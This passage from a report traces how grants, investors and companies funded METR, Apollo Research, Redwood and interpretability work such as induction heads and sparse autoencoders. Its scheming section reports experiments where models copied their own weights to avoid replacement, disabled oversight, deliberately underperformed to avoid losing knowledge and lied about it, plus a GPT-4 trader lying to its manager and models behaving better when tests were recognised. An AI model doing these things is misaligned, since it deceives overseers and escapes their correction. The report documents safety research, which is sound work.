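But METR began its work on time horizons before the award. It offered rewards for hard agent tasks 12 days after it took its new name, and in May 2024 it was looking for engineers to build tests of AI research ability. Others could use the method too, since Cybench had already used human solving times before the award. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 2,529 hours of human timing in the 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues would have cost about $250,000, which several of Open Philanthropy's benchmark grants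 could have covered. The larger expense is a permanent staff that can test one new model after another.

METR competes for those people with AI companies, from which it takes no payment for evaluations. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR was willing to take donations from individual company employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

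METR still depends on AI companies for free access to their models, and it acknowledges that this gives it a conflicting incentive. A company that disliked a report could withdraw that access, which no donor could replace. METR can pay to test any public model, but it needs permission to study a model before release or to look at how a company monitors its agents.

METR describes the Audacious award as its first funding on an institutional scale. Its list of supporters also includes SFF, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, a fund run by Longview Philanthropy and the UK's AI Security Institute. Open Philanthropy is not on the list, which is incomplete. Its known contribution was its support for ARC, though Ajeya Cotra, who wrote most of its 2023 call for agent benchmarks, now works at METR. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

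By 2026 money was no longer scarce. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, more than four times its share of the Audacious award.

### How Apollo Research began

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, was a doctoral student in machine learning in Tübingen, Germany, when he received his first AI safety grant. In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave him $30,103, or about $3,350 a month, for nine months of safety research alongside his doctorate. The grantmakers later started the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose page on the grant, *Marius Hobbhahn*, lists Apollo's founding among the results.

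That claim seems to give a part-time stipend too much credit. Hobbhahn was already publishing safety research online, which was one reason the grantmakers chose him. He also worked for Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI. The stipend probably gave him more time for a subject he had already taken up.

Open Philanthropy separately funded independent research by Jérémy Scheurer, who became one of Apollo's first researchers. The grant may have kept him in AI safety until there was an organisation for him to join. But Apollo launched several months before he could start, so its founding did not depend on him.

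Apollo Research announced itself at the end of May 2023 with a team of eight. It aimed to detect deception in AI models, partly by testing their behaviour and partly through interpretability research. It had enough money to begin but was $1.4 million short for its first year, and did not plan to hire anyone else until it had closed that gap. It thought it could make good use of $4–6 million more, and within days raised that estimate to $7–10 million.

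In June, Open Philanthropy granted Apollo $1,535,480, slightly more than the gap. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* gives startup costs as the grant's purpose, but Apollo already had a team and an agenda by then, and the grant allowed it to grow. The money could also have mattered earlier if Open Philanthropy had privately promised it before the launch, since people leave jobs more readily when they expect to be paid.

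SFF's $882,000 grant the same year would have covered 63% of the gap. Open Philanthropy followed with $2,178,700 in general support in 2024. It provided 81% of the $4.6 million in these three grants. Apollo was still looking for donors around the end of 2024, according to its *Apollo 18-Month Update*.

### Would Apollo exist without MATS?

In a 2024 survey by the fellowship programme MATS, one former participant wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". People usually attribute this view to Hobbhahn, an alumnus. MATS published the answer anonymously, but few people other than the founders would know.

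If the answer did come from a founder, it deserves some weight, because founders know what they were planning before the programme and how they met their colleagues. They also have little reason to credit others for their own organisation. MATS could plausibly have helped, since it brings together people with similar research interests for months, and someone starting an organisation needs colleagues they trust. Apollo said in its launch announcement that its starting team was unusually large partly because many of its members had worked together before.

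However, a founder can't observe what would have happened otherwise. Hobbhahn was already doing safety research, and might have met different people and started something similar a year later. The sentence could mean that Apollo itself wouldn't exist or that no organisation like it would. In the same survey, the founder of Timaeus, a research organisation, gave a more careful answer, that its agenda would probably have appeared anyway but that MATS had sped it up by more than a year. MATS also chose which answers to publish, and ended the report with a request for donations.

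LTFF's grantmakers, MATS and Open Philanthropy can each count Apollo as a success. They may all be right, since an organisation can fail if it lacks a founder with time, a team or a budget. But adding up the successes each funder reports would count Apollo three times, and would credit Open Philanthropy twice because it also funded MATS.

### The scheming experiments

Apollo's best-known work is about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal its developers don't want. In December 2024 Alexander Meinke and five colleagues at Apollo published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. They tested six models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in six situations where scheming would help the model reach a goal.

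In one situation, the researchers told the model to advance renewable energy at all costs and gave it routine work for an energy company. The model read in a company memo that a new model with a different goal would soon replace it. It also found what looked like its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a way to copy them to the new model's server. The files were fake, so nothing could escape. The researchers watched whether the model copied itself, then asked it what it had done.

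Another test examined whether a model would deliberately perform poorly. The model had the goal of contributing to mathematical research and took an arithmetic test. Before the test, it came across a document stating that its developers would remove its knowledge of arithmetic if it scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 99% when the document offered a reward for a high score.

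Five of the six models, all but GPT-4o, schemed in at least one situation. According to OpenAI's safety report on o1, the model tried to disable the software overseeing it in only 5% of runs and tried to copy itself in only 2%. But once o1 had schemed, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions. The models often spelled out the plan in their written reasoning, so the scheming is unlikely to have been accidental.

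The experiments show that these models could scheme, but provide much less evidence about whether they would in ordinary use. The researchers had mostly ordered the models to pursue a goal above everything else, then gave them a convenient opportunity to scheme. A model that follows such an order is in one sense being obedient. In some cases, though, models schemed without the order. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also underperformed on the arithmetic test when nobody had given it a goal.

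In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI tried to train the tendency away by teaching models to read and reason about rules against covert action before acting. Across a broad set of tests, the share of runs in which o3 acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of that improvement may not be real, because the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested.

### Apollo becomes a company

In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The venture capital firm 50Y led its first investment round, and investors offered more money than Apollo wanted. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer. The nonprofit was to spend its remaining money on its original mission.

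Apollo now sells Watcher, a product that monitors AI coding agents. It blocks dangerous actions, such as leaking a password, as they happen, and lets a customer's security staff review what agents did earlier. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) also reports that evaluations had become its second research priority, behind studying how scheming arises in training, because tests of current models can't show what the next ones will do. Donors still pay for part of this research and for some of the policy work.

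Apollo's founders had considered forming a limited for-profit company from the beginning. In their launch announcement, they said the choice between that and a nonprofit depended partly on how much philanthropic funding was available. They said they might sell auditing and interpretability tools, but worried that the need for revenue could pull them away from safety. So if Open Philanthropy had turned Apollo down in 2023, the most likely result may have been a smaller nonprofit or a company. A company probably would not have spent its first 18 months on the same research, because no customer in 2023 needed to know whether a model would scheme, and very few businesses had coding agents to monitor.

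### Did companies and governments want evaluators anyway?

AI companies had reasons to want outside tests. A good result from an independent group reassures customers and regulators more than one from the company, and outside specialists may find problems that staff have missed. OpenAI and Anthropic let Barnes's team test their models before it became a separate organisation.

But this early interest did not last. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Stein-Perlman (2024) noted that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. METR's staff thought at the time that outside evaluation was limited more by companies' reluctance to share access and information than by METR's lack of capacity. If so, more money in early 2024 would not have led to many more tests of unreleased models.

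The companies later cooperated much more. Both METR and Apollo tested OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists seven models whose published safety reports include Apollo's results, from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. In 2026, six Apollo evaluators worked with OpenAI for four months, and METR spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents.

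METR helped to create this demand. In September 2023 it argued for responsible scaling policies, which tie a company's safeguards to the measured capabilities of its models. By February 2025 METR could list eight companies with published safety policies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Some of the demand for evaluations in 2025 might not have existed without METR, so that demand is weak evidence that METR would have existed without grants.

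Companies could also have done the tests themselves. OpenAI set up a team for dangerous capabilities in October 2023, and Barnes could have worked on something similar without leaving OpenAI. Many of the same measurements would then have come from people whose employer had an interest in the results.

Governments became involved too late to explain why either group started. Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, a year after ARC Evals began and a month before Apollo's launch. That November, Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same week.

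The evaluators were useful to these governments from the start. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, its staff advised the British taskforce and gave a presentation at the summit. They demonstrated an experiment led by Scheurer in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, used an illegal tip and then lied about it to its manager. If Apollo had not existed, the new institute might have hired some of the same people. They would have had secure salaries and probably better access to models, but less freedom to choose their research or criticise government policy.

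### Which steps needed a particular grant?

The table gives a judgment on each step. "Replacement" means money or help that would have let roughly the same people do roughly the same work at about the same time.

| Step | What made it possible | Was a replacement likely? |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals starts, 2022 | ARC's donors | Only from a few AI safety funders |
| Tests of GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | ARC's donors and the companies' permission | Money perhaps; permission no |
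| METR becomes independent, December 2023 | SFF and other donors | Yes |
| METR expands, from October 2024 | Audacious Project | In part |
| Hobbhahn does safety research, 2022 | LTFF stipend | Yes |
| Apollo's team forms, 2023 | MATS and unnamed first donors | Uncertain |
| Apollo's first year of growth | Open Philanthropy | In part |
| Apollo's scheming research, 2024 | Mainly Open Philanthropy | Doubtful at the same scale |
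| Apollo builds products, 2026 | Investors | No grant needed |

METR depended most on philanthropy at the beginning. In 2022 there was no market for testing whether a model could copy itself, because no model could, and no government had an office for it. Only donors who already worried about such risks would pay for the work. ARC had more than one such donor, so it is hard to call any single grant indispensable, but if none of them had given, Barnes would probably have had to do the work inside a company.

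By the time of the Audacious award, METR had tested GPT-4 and had a plan that could win over donors from outside the field. Open Philanthropy was also spending heavily on evaluations that year and could have paid for some of the expansion. Without the award METR would probably have survived but grown more slowly. METR relies more on donors in general than Apollo does, because it has chosen to stay independent and so can't sell its services to the companies it tests.

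For Apollo, the two Open Philanthropy grants mattered most. SFF could have kept a smaller team going, and investors might have backed a company, but neither was likely to pay for a group of that size to study deception for its own sake in 2023 and 2024. The research built Apollo's reputation, which helped it raise money from investors two years later. Philanthropy probably deserves credit for the nonprofit that ran the scheming experiments. The case for crediting it with the company that sells Watcher is weaker, because by 2026 the spread of coding agents had given other founders the same opportunity.

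## Did interpretability grow through grants or through company laboratories?

METR and Apollo needed donors because companies had little reason to pay for an outside critic. The most influential line of interpretability research, by contrast, began at AI companies. Redwood Research, one of the best-funded nonprofits to work on interpretability, took it up after reading a company's unpublished drafts.

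### The Circuits articles

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020) proposed studying a neural network as biologists study a cell, one part at a time. All six authors worked at OpenAI. They made three claims, which they called speculative: networks consist of features that people can understand, such as curves or dog heads; the connections between features form circuits, which carry out algorithms that people can read; and similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

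Their best evidence came from neurons in the vision network InceptionV1 that each respond to curves at one angle. When the researchers slowly rotated a picture, one neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started. They also set the connections by hand, following their explanation of how the detectors work, and the result behaved much like the original. Other neurons were harder to explain this way, including one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

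The team invited outsiders to join in. Distill, the online journal that published the articles, ran them as an open-ended series with a public chat channel, where newcomers could ask for small projects. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to divide up.

Open Philanthropy's three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 overlapped with this work. But the grant was for general support, Microsoft had agreed by 2019 to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, and Chris Olah had already worked on the subject at Google. The articles would very probably have appeared without the grant.

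### Why induction heads drew people in

When Olah and others left OpenAI to start Anthropic, they continued their interpretability research there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the founders made it central to the company's direction and turned it towards language models. The first large result, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), came out on 22 December 2021. The second, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), followed in March 2022 and described a simple mechanism called an induction head.

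Suppose that a story introduces someone called Marta Quillby and mentions Marta again a few sentences later. A language model can predict the surname even if it never saw the name in training. It does this with two attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each word onto the word after it, so "Quillby" now carries a record that it followed "Marta". When the text reaches "Marta" again, the second head, called the induction head, looks for a word that followed "Marta", finds "Quillby" and raises its probability. The rule works for any pair of words:

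$$[A][B]\,\ldots\,[A] \rightarrow [B]$$

Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads produce most of in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict better as a text goes on. This ability also lets people teach a model a task by putting a few examples in the prompt, which had made GPT-3 famous. The researchers followed 34 models through training and measured how much better each predicted the 500th piece of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, most of this advantage appeared abruptly, early in training, just as induction heads formed. Models with one layer can't form induction heads, and they showed no such jump. When the team changed a model's design so that the heads formed at a different point in training, the jump in in-context learning shifted too.

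In small models, the researchers could disable the induction heads and see the ability disappear. For large models, they had mostly correlational evidence that these heads account for most of the ability, and they rated that evidence as medium.

Induction heads occur in models small enough to run on one graphics card, so students and independent researchers could build on this result. Universities also began to teach it. Course notes from David Bau's lab trace Anthropic's papers back to the Distill articles and assign later papers that extend the method.

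### How Redwood took up the subject

Open Philanthropy's 2021 grants to Redwood were for general support and did not require it to work on interpretability. Redwood's first project was to train a classifier that would stop a language model from writing story continuations in which someone gets hurt.

Redwood added interpretability in late 2021. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, two of its leaders, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, recall that Anthropic had shared the unpublished work that became the *Mathematical Framework*. They say that the subject looked promising, that it suited Shlegeris's liking for mathematics, and that Paul Christiano thought it a reasonable idea. Neither leader mentions pressure from a funder. Such pressure is possible, since Nick Beckstead investigated the 2021 grants and was also running the call for proposals that contained Olah's interpretability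 section, though that section also came from Anthropic.

So a philanthropist paid researchers to work on an idea that came from a company. The funding may have added fewer researchers to the subfield than it seems to have, because Shlegeris says Redwood and Anthropic were competing for some of the same people. Anyone who would otherwise have joined Olah's team would have worked in the subfield anyway.

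Shlegeris encouraged Kevin Wang to find the biggest circuit ever, and the result was the GPT-2 study by Wang and colleagues. In "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the keys to", the circuit works in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "Tom" has appeared twice.
2. Others turn the model's attention away from "Tom".
3. A last group copies the remaining name, "Anna", to the output.

To find these heads, the researchers ran the model on a sentence and replaced one head's output with what it had produced for the same sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Anna" shrank sharply, that head mattered. They started with the heads that write the answer and worked backwards. They found induction heads in the model's first step, where these heads help to detect the repeated name.

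Two heads in the circuit also made the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy the name, backup heads that had been doing little took over. This is a problem for the whole method, because disabling a part can change how the rest of the network works and so hide what that part was doing.

Researchers were still using the task in May 2026. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because there is so much earlier work to compare with. Redwood has not always received the credit, though. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 attributed the circuit to Anthropic. The error is small, but it shows how a company can get the credit for a grant-funded result.

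### Redwood loses faith

During 2022 Redwood developed causal scrubbing, a test that numerically scores explanations of a network's behaviour. Its staff tested other researchers' published explanations and found the scores unimpressive. Ryan Greenblatt meanwhile tried to work out how very small models choose between "is" and "was". Greenblatt found a long list of small rules, adjustments to those rules and exceptions, but no shorter description. Most of this work was never published.

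By December 2022, Shlegeris doubted that the approach was worth much of Redwood's effort, and the organisation soon moved to other work. He and Greenblatt now think they should have skipped interpretability altogether.

Open Philanthropy kept funding Redwood through its change of direction. It followed its 18-month grant of August 2022 with another in 2023, bringing its total to $25.4 million. About a third of Redwood's early funding went not to research but to Constellation, a shared office it ran for other AI safety groups. Outside reviewers in 2023 admired the circuit paper but thought it no more impressive than two others from the same period, one mainly by two independent researchers and one by two doctoral students. If they were right, much smaller grants could have funded research of similar quality.

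Redwood also ran its first bootcamp in December 2021, giving about 40 participants three weeks of intensive practice in machine learning. Shlegeris says that many of them, perhaps most, now work on AI safety, but that a lot of those would have chosen to do so without Redwood.

### Who paid for Anthropic's team?

Anthropic's first two investment rounds came largely from people who worried about AI risk:

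| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, James McClave, Center for Emerging Risk Research |
| Series B, April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX | Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, Tallinn, McClave, Center for Emerging Risk Research |

The names in the first row come from AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021), and those in the second from SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Tallinn was also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz was the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures, is a grantmaker. Ellison and Singh were Bankman-Fried's colleagues.

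FTX supplied about $500 million, or 86% of the second round. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a news summary from late 2022, reports that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to more than 70 AI organisations. As much as 94% of that total was this single purchase of shares in a company that trains large models, so the total is a poor measure of FTX's support for AI safety.

The investors' motives suggest that this was philanthropic steering. Anthropic (2021) promised "steerable, interpretable, and robust" systems and listed the circuits research among its team's earlier work, so the first investors knew they were partly funding interpretability. An ordinary venture capitalist might have pressed for a product sooner.

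The founders had chosen interpretability before they raised the money, and had been doing it for years, so the investors did not set the research agenda. A minority shareholder can do little if a company changes its research subject, unlike a grantmaker, who can decline to renew a grant. FTX had especially little control because Amodei, by his own account, gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board.

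The interpretability team also cost very little compared with the company as a whole. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) reported that the team had 17 members and that 10 people had joined in 2023. Unless several had left, the team had about seven members at the start of 2023. At the $600,000 per person that McAleese assumed for safety staff, seven people cost about $4 million a year, less than 1% of the Series B, so Anthropic could have kept them on with a far smaller round.

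Anthropic might have failed without early money from investors who cared about safety. This risk was more serious in 2021 than later, though the founders had helped to build GPT-3 and would have interested other investors. Google invested about $300 million in Anthropic less than a year after the FTX investment. This suggests that a shortage of money would not have lasted long, but Google invested after ChatGPT's release, so it does not prove that similar money was available in April 2022.

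Investments also differ from grants because they can return money. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying customers and other creditors. Investors who kept their shares could one day give the profits away, possibly to AI safety. Early investment in Anthropic is therefore best treated as a separate category. It helped to build the company that employed the team, at little or no final cost to the investors, but there is no sign that it changed what the team studied.

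### Public money and open tools

Researchers outside companies could not examine the inner workings of the largest models. University groups can download models with public weights, but running the biggest ones takes more graphics cards than most groups own.

In 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $9 million to a project led by Bau to deal with this. The project, called the National Deep Inference Fabric, keeps large open models running on shared computers. A researcher writes a short program that reads or changes a model's internal activations, sends it over the internet and gets the results back. Many people can share one copy of the model, and each needs only a laptop. The project's software, NNsight, also works on small models without the shared computers.

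The award was about five times the $1.8 million in grants that Open Philanthropy is known to have made to Bau's group between 2022 and 2024. It also paid for a service that researchers could use without applying to the funder, which project grants rarely cover.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of both Anthropic papers, wrote another widely used tool after leaving the company. As an independent researcher, he found the public software for interpretability frustrating, and he knew what to build because he had used better tools at Anthropic. His tool was first called Easy-Transformer, the name under which Wang and colleagues released their code, and it later became TransformerLens. Open Philanthropy's $70,000 grant to Nanda was small, but a tool like this reaches many people who receive no grant.

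### Start-ups

Goodfire is by far the best-funded interpretability start-up. It sells tools for inspecting and adjusting models, and works with biologists to find out what scientific models have learned from their data. It raised $7 million in 2024, $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026, when investors valued it at $1.25 billion. The three rounds total about 19 times the $10.8 million in philanthropic interpretability grants counted earlier.

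Menlo Ventures, already a large investor in Anthropic, led the 2025 round, and Anthropic also invested. Amodei wrote that month that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups and would try to use interpretability commercially, especially in industries where customers need explanations. He gave the example of mortgage lending, where the law sometimes requires lenders to explain their decisions.

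This commercial demand explains the investment better than AI safety grants do. It may also change the direction of the research, because a customer who wants a more accurate medical model will pay for different work than a donor who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its developers.

### What the companies are doing now

Anthropic estimated in 2024 that the world had perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability, about a third of them on its own team. Amodei set a goal of being able to reliably detect most problems in a model by looking inside it by 2027. Anthropic used interpretability in its safety checks before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Researchers found internal features that were active when the model seemed to recognise a test. When they suppressed some of these features, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good behaviour in tests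 may have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

Google DeepMind has lowered its ambitions for interpretability. In 2023 its team tested whether circuit analysis could work on a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small by studying how Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. In late 2025 the team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks researchers to start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and use whichever method does best, even if it explains little about the network. Nanda, who now leads the team, presents the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as a way to have more impact on today's models.

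AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* describes a growing dispute among experts over whether this research is worth pursuing after more than a decade of work.

Redwood reached much the same view about three years before DeepMind, and by 2023 its staff wanted to compare every new method with the simplest alternative. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals also favoured practical uses over complete explanations, months before DeepMind's announcement. Nothing public shows that DeepMind changed course because of the call, and all three organisations could see for themselves that simple methods kept matching complicated ones.

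### Did early grants draw in the later money?

If grants had drawn in companies and investors, they should have produced people or results that the companies then paid for. Several researchers' careers show how this could have worked:

| Researcher | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Anthropic, then independent research with an Open Philanthropy grant | Google DeepMind |
| Arthur Conmy | Redwood Research | Google DeepMind |
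| Sam Marks | Northeastern, in a post paid for by Open Philanthropy | Anthropic |
| Monte MacDiarmid | Award from Open Philanthropy's 2021 call | Anthropic |
| Lee Sharkey | Apollo Research | Goodfire |
| Tom McGrath | Google DeepMind | Goodfire |

Five of the six had philanthropic funding before their later jobs. The grants may have mattered most for Marks, who came to Northeastern from a doctorate in pure mathematics and could have left for a different career. There, he, Bau and others wrote a study of circuits in a small language model, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* recommended to readers in 2024. Nanda's grant can't have introduced him to interpretability, since he had already worked on it at Anthropic. All six succeeded, and a complete list would include grantees who left the field.

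Companies had reasons to hire interpretability researchers before any of these people were available. Anthropic committed to interpretability in 2021, before Open Philanthropy made its academic awards. Anthropic's published results and the general rush into AI were much more visible to Goodfire's investors than a few university grants.

The grants therefore probably had more effect on who could take part than on whether companies would pay for the work. Without them, interpretability research in 2023 would have been more concentrated in two or three companies, with fewer public tools and fewer outsiders checking the companies' claims.

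The NSF award is the most plausible case of philanthropic money attracting other money. Open Philanthropy had funded language-model research in Bau's group for about two years when the award was made public, and successful earlier work helps an applicant for a large public grant. But Bau's best-known paper on language models appeared before his first award from Open Philanthropy, so he might have persuaded the NSF without Open Philanthropy's funding. His NSF proposal would help settle this, because it should list the earlier results he relied on and the people he already had to build the system.

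## Did funded fellowships cause the sparse autoencoder boom of 2023 and 2024?

In late 2022 a small start-up published a method for using sparse autoencoders to find features inside a neural network. Two years later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all trained large sparse autoencoders, and the method dominated interpretability research. Fellows of the MATS mentorship programme wrote many of the papers. The fellowships could have led to the original idea, brought more people to it, or determined the direction of the research, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

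### Why single neurons are hard to read

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own pattern of activity across many neurons, which can be pictured as a direction in space. With 512 neurons, only 512 directions can be at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly at right angles.

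Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. This does little harm when only a few are active at once, as is usual, since hardly any text is a web request, an academic citation and Korean at the same time. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks. When features were common, a network stored only the two most important ones. As features became rarer, it stored more of them than it had dimensions.

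### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes the network's activations at one point, a list of numbers *x*, and turns them into a longer list of feature strengths *f*. It then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training sets the numbers in the grids *W*ₑ and *W*_d and in the offsets *b*ₑ and *b*_d. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W*_d is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at one. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activations plus a penalty on the total strength of the features:

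$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons but three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). For simplicity, assume the offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same three directions. If the activations are *x* = (−1.2, −1.6), multiplying them by each direction gives −1.2, −1.6 and 2. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so *f* = (0, 0, 2). The decoder then multiplies the third direction by 2, which gives (−1.2, −1.6) and recovers *x* exactly.

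The strengths (0.6, 0.8, 3) would also rebuild *x* perfectly, but they add up to 4.4 instead of 2. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.44 for these strengths and 0.2 for the single feature, so it favours the one-feature explanation.

The method makes mistakes when overlapping features are active together. If the first and third features both have strength 2, then *x* = (0.8, −1.6), and the encoder gives each a strength of only 0.8. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so most directions overlap much less than in this example.

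The training doesn't guarantee that people can interpret a feature or that the network uses it. Researchers have to check both afterwards, with tests like those Lindsey and colleagues ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Who developed the method

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders is much older than language models. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding to study vision in the 1990s, and Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied a related method to a language model in 2021.

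In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They invented a set of features, mixed them into artificial activations with half as many dimensions as features, and checked whether an autoencoder could recover the originals. They were slightly surprised that it could, even when they varied the sparsity penalty almost tenfold or allowed up to eight times as many features as necessary. The results looked different on activations from a small language model, and they could not tell whether they had found the real features. They published the work unfinished so that others could build on it.

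*Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* explains that Conjecture's code was proprietary, so outside researchers wrote and shared their own. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also repeated the experiment by then.

Some of the outsiders then moved on to real models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (September 2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained autoencoders on two small public models. GPT-4 described each feature after reading texts that activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict how active the feature would be on other texts. Each feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and real activity. In early layers the features scored much better than neurons or the results of older statistical methods, but in the last layer the advantage almost disappeared. Even the good scores were modest. The first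 five features in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

Cunningham and colleagues also used the kind of sentence that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2, and they could change the model's answer by editing fewer features than an older method needed. But the autoencoders lost information. Replacing one layer's activations in the smaller model with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word.

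*Towards Monosemanticity* followed on 4 October 2023. Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single layer of 512 neurons but trained the autoencoder on 8 billion data points, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues had used. They looked most closely at a version with 4,096 features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction kept 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. With 131,072 features and a lighter sparsity penalty, this rose to 94.5%. Broad features split into narrower ones as the number of features grew, so it was unclear whether there was a correct number of features.

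Applying the method to a commercial model mostly took engineering and money. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given word or piece of a word. Some features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, responded to the same idea in several languages and in pictures. However, 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder, all but about 12 million, were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million pieces of text.

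*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after the texts that activate them most strongly. Most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature has nothing to do with the bridge, so the name overstates how well anyone understands the feature.

OpenAI's June 2024 version dropped the penalty and kept a fixed number of the strongest features. That year, DeepMind published two designs of its own and a large public collection of trained autoencoders called Gemma Scope.

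| Date | Work | Done by | Paid for by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Toy models of superposition | Anthropic | The company |
| December 2022 | First sparse autoencoder report | Conjecture | The company |
| September 2023 | Autoencoders for small public models | Cunningham and colleagues | MATS, LTFF, Open Philanthropy, donated computing |
| October 2023 | One-layer model | Anthropic | The company |
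| May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic | The company |
| May to July 2024 | Gated and JumpReLU designs, Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | The company |
| June 2024 | TopK design | OpenAI | The company |
| July 2024 | BatchTopK and p-annealing designs | MATS fellows with mentors and other co-authors | Partly MATS |
| December 2024 | Matryoshka design | MATS fellows with Neel Nanda and another researcher | Partly MATS |

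### Did fellows start the idea?

The idea did not come from the fellowships. Anthropic had proposed this general approach to superposition in 2022, and Conjecture had tested the sparse autoencoder itself before the fellows' paper. Bricken and colleagues write that Sharkey's team deserves credit for focusing on it while Anthropic was exploring several approaches.

Anthropic's 2023 paper also came out only a few weeks after the fellows' paper, too soon to be a response to it. Two dozen people could hardly have planned, run and written up such a large study in that time. The fellows' earlier interim reports may have encouraged Anthropic, since Bricken and colleagues mention the work of Cunningham's team as a sign that the method could work on larger models. But Anthropic also had its own preliminary results, which suggested this too.

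Philanthropy paid for much of the second, independent study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Of its five authors, Hoagy Cunningham had help from MATS, Logan Riggs had support from the LTFF, and Robert Huben had an Open Philanthropy grant. Sharkey had moved to Apollo Research, which relied on donors. The cloud company CoreWeave provided computing through EleutherAI, and OpenAI gave credits for its models. MATS's page for the paper lists 1,062 citations. It names only Cunningham as a MATS fellow, so it would be wrong to credit the whole paper to the programme.

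Without these grants, Anthropic would very probably have published the same results at the same time. The grant-funded team gave outsiders more reason to believe those results by finding similar things in different models with its own code. Cunningham later joined Anthropic and co-authored the Claude 3 Sonnet study.

### How much of the work did fellows do?

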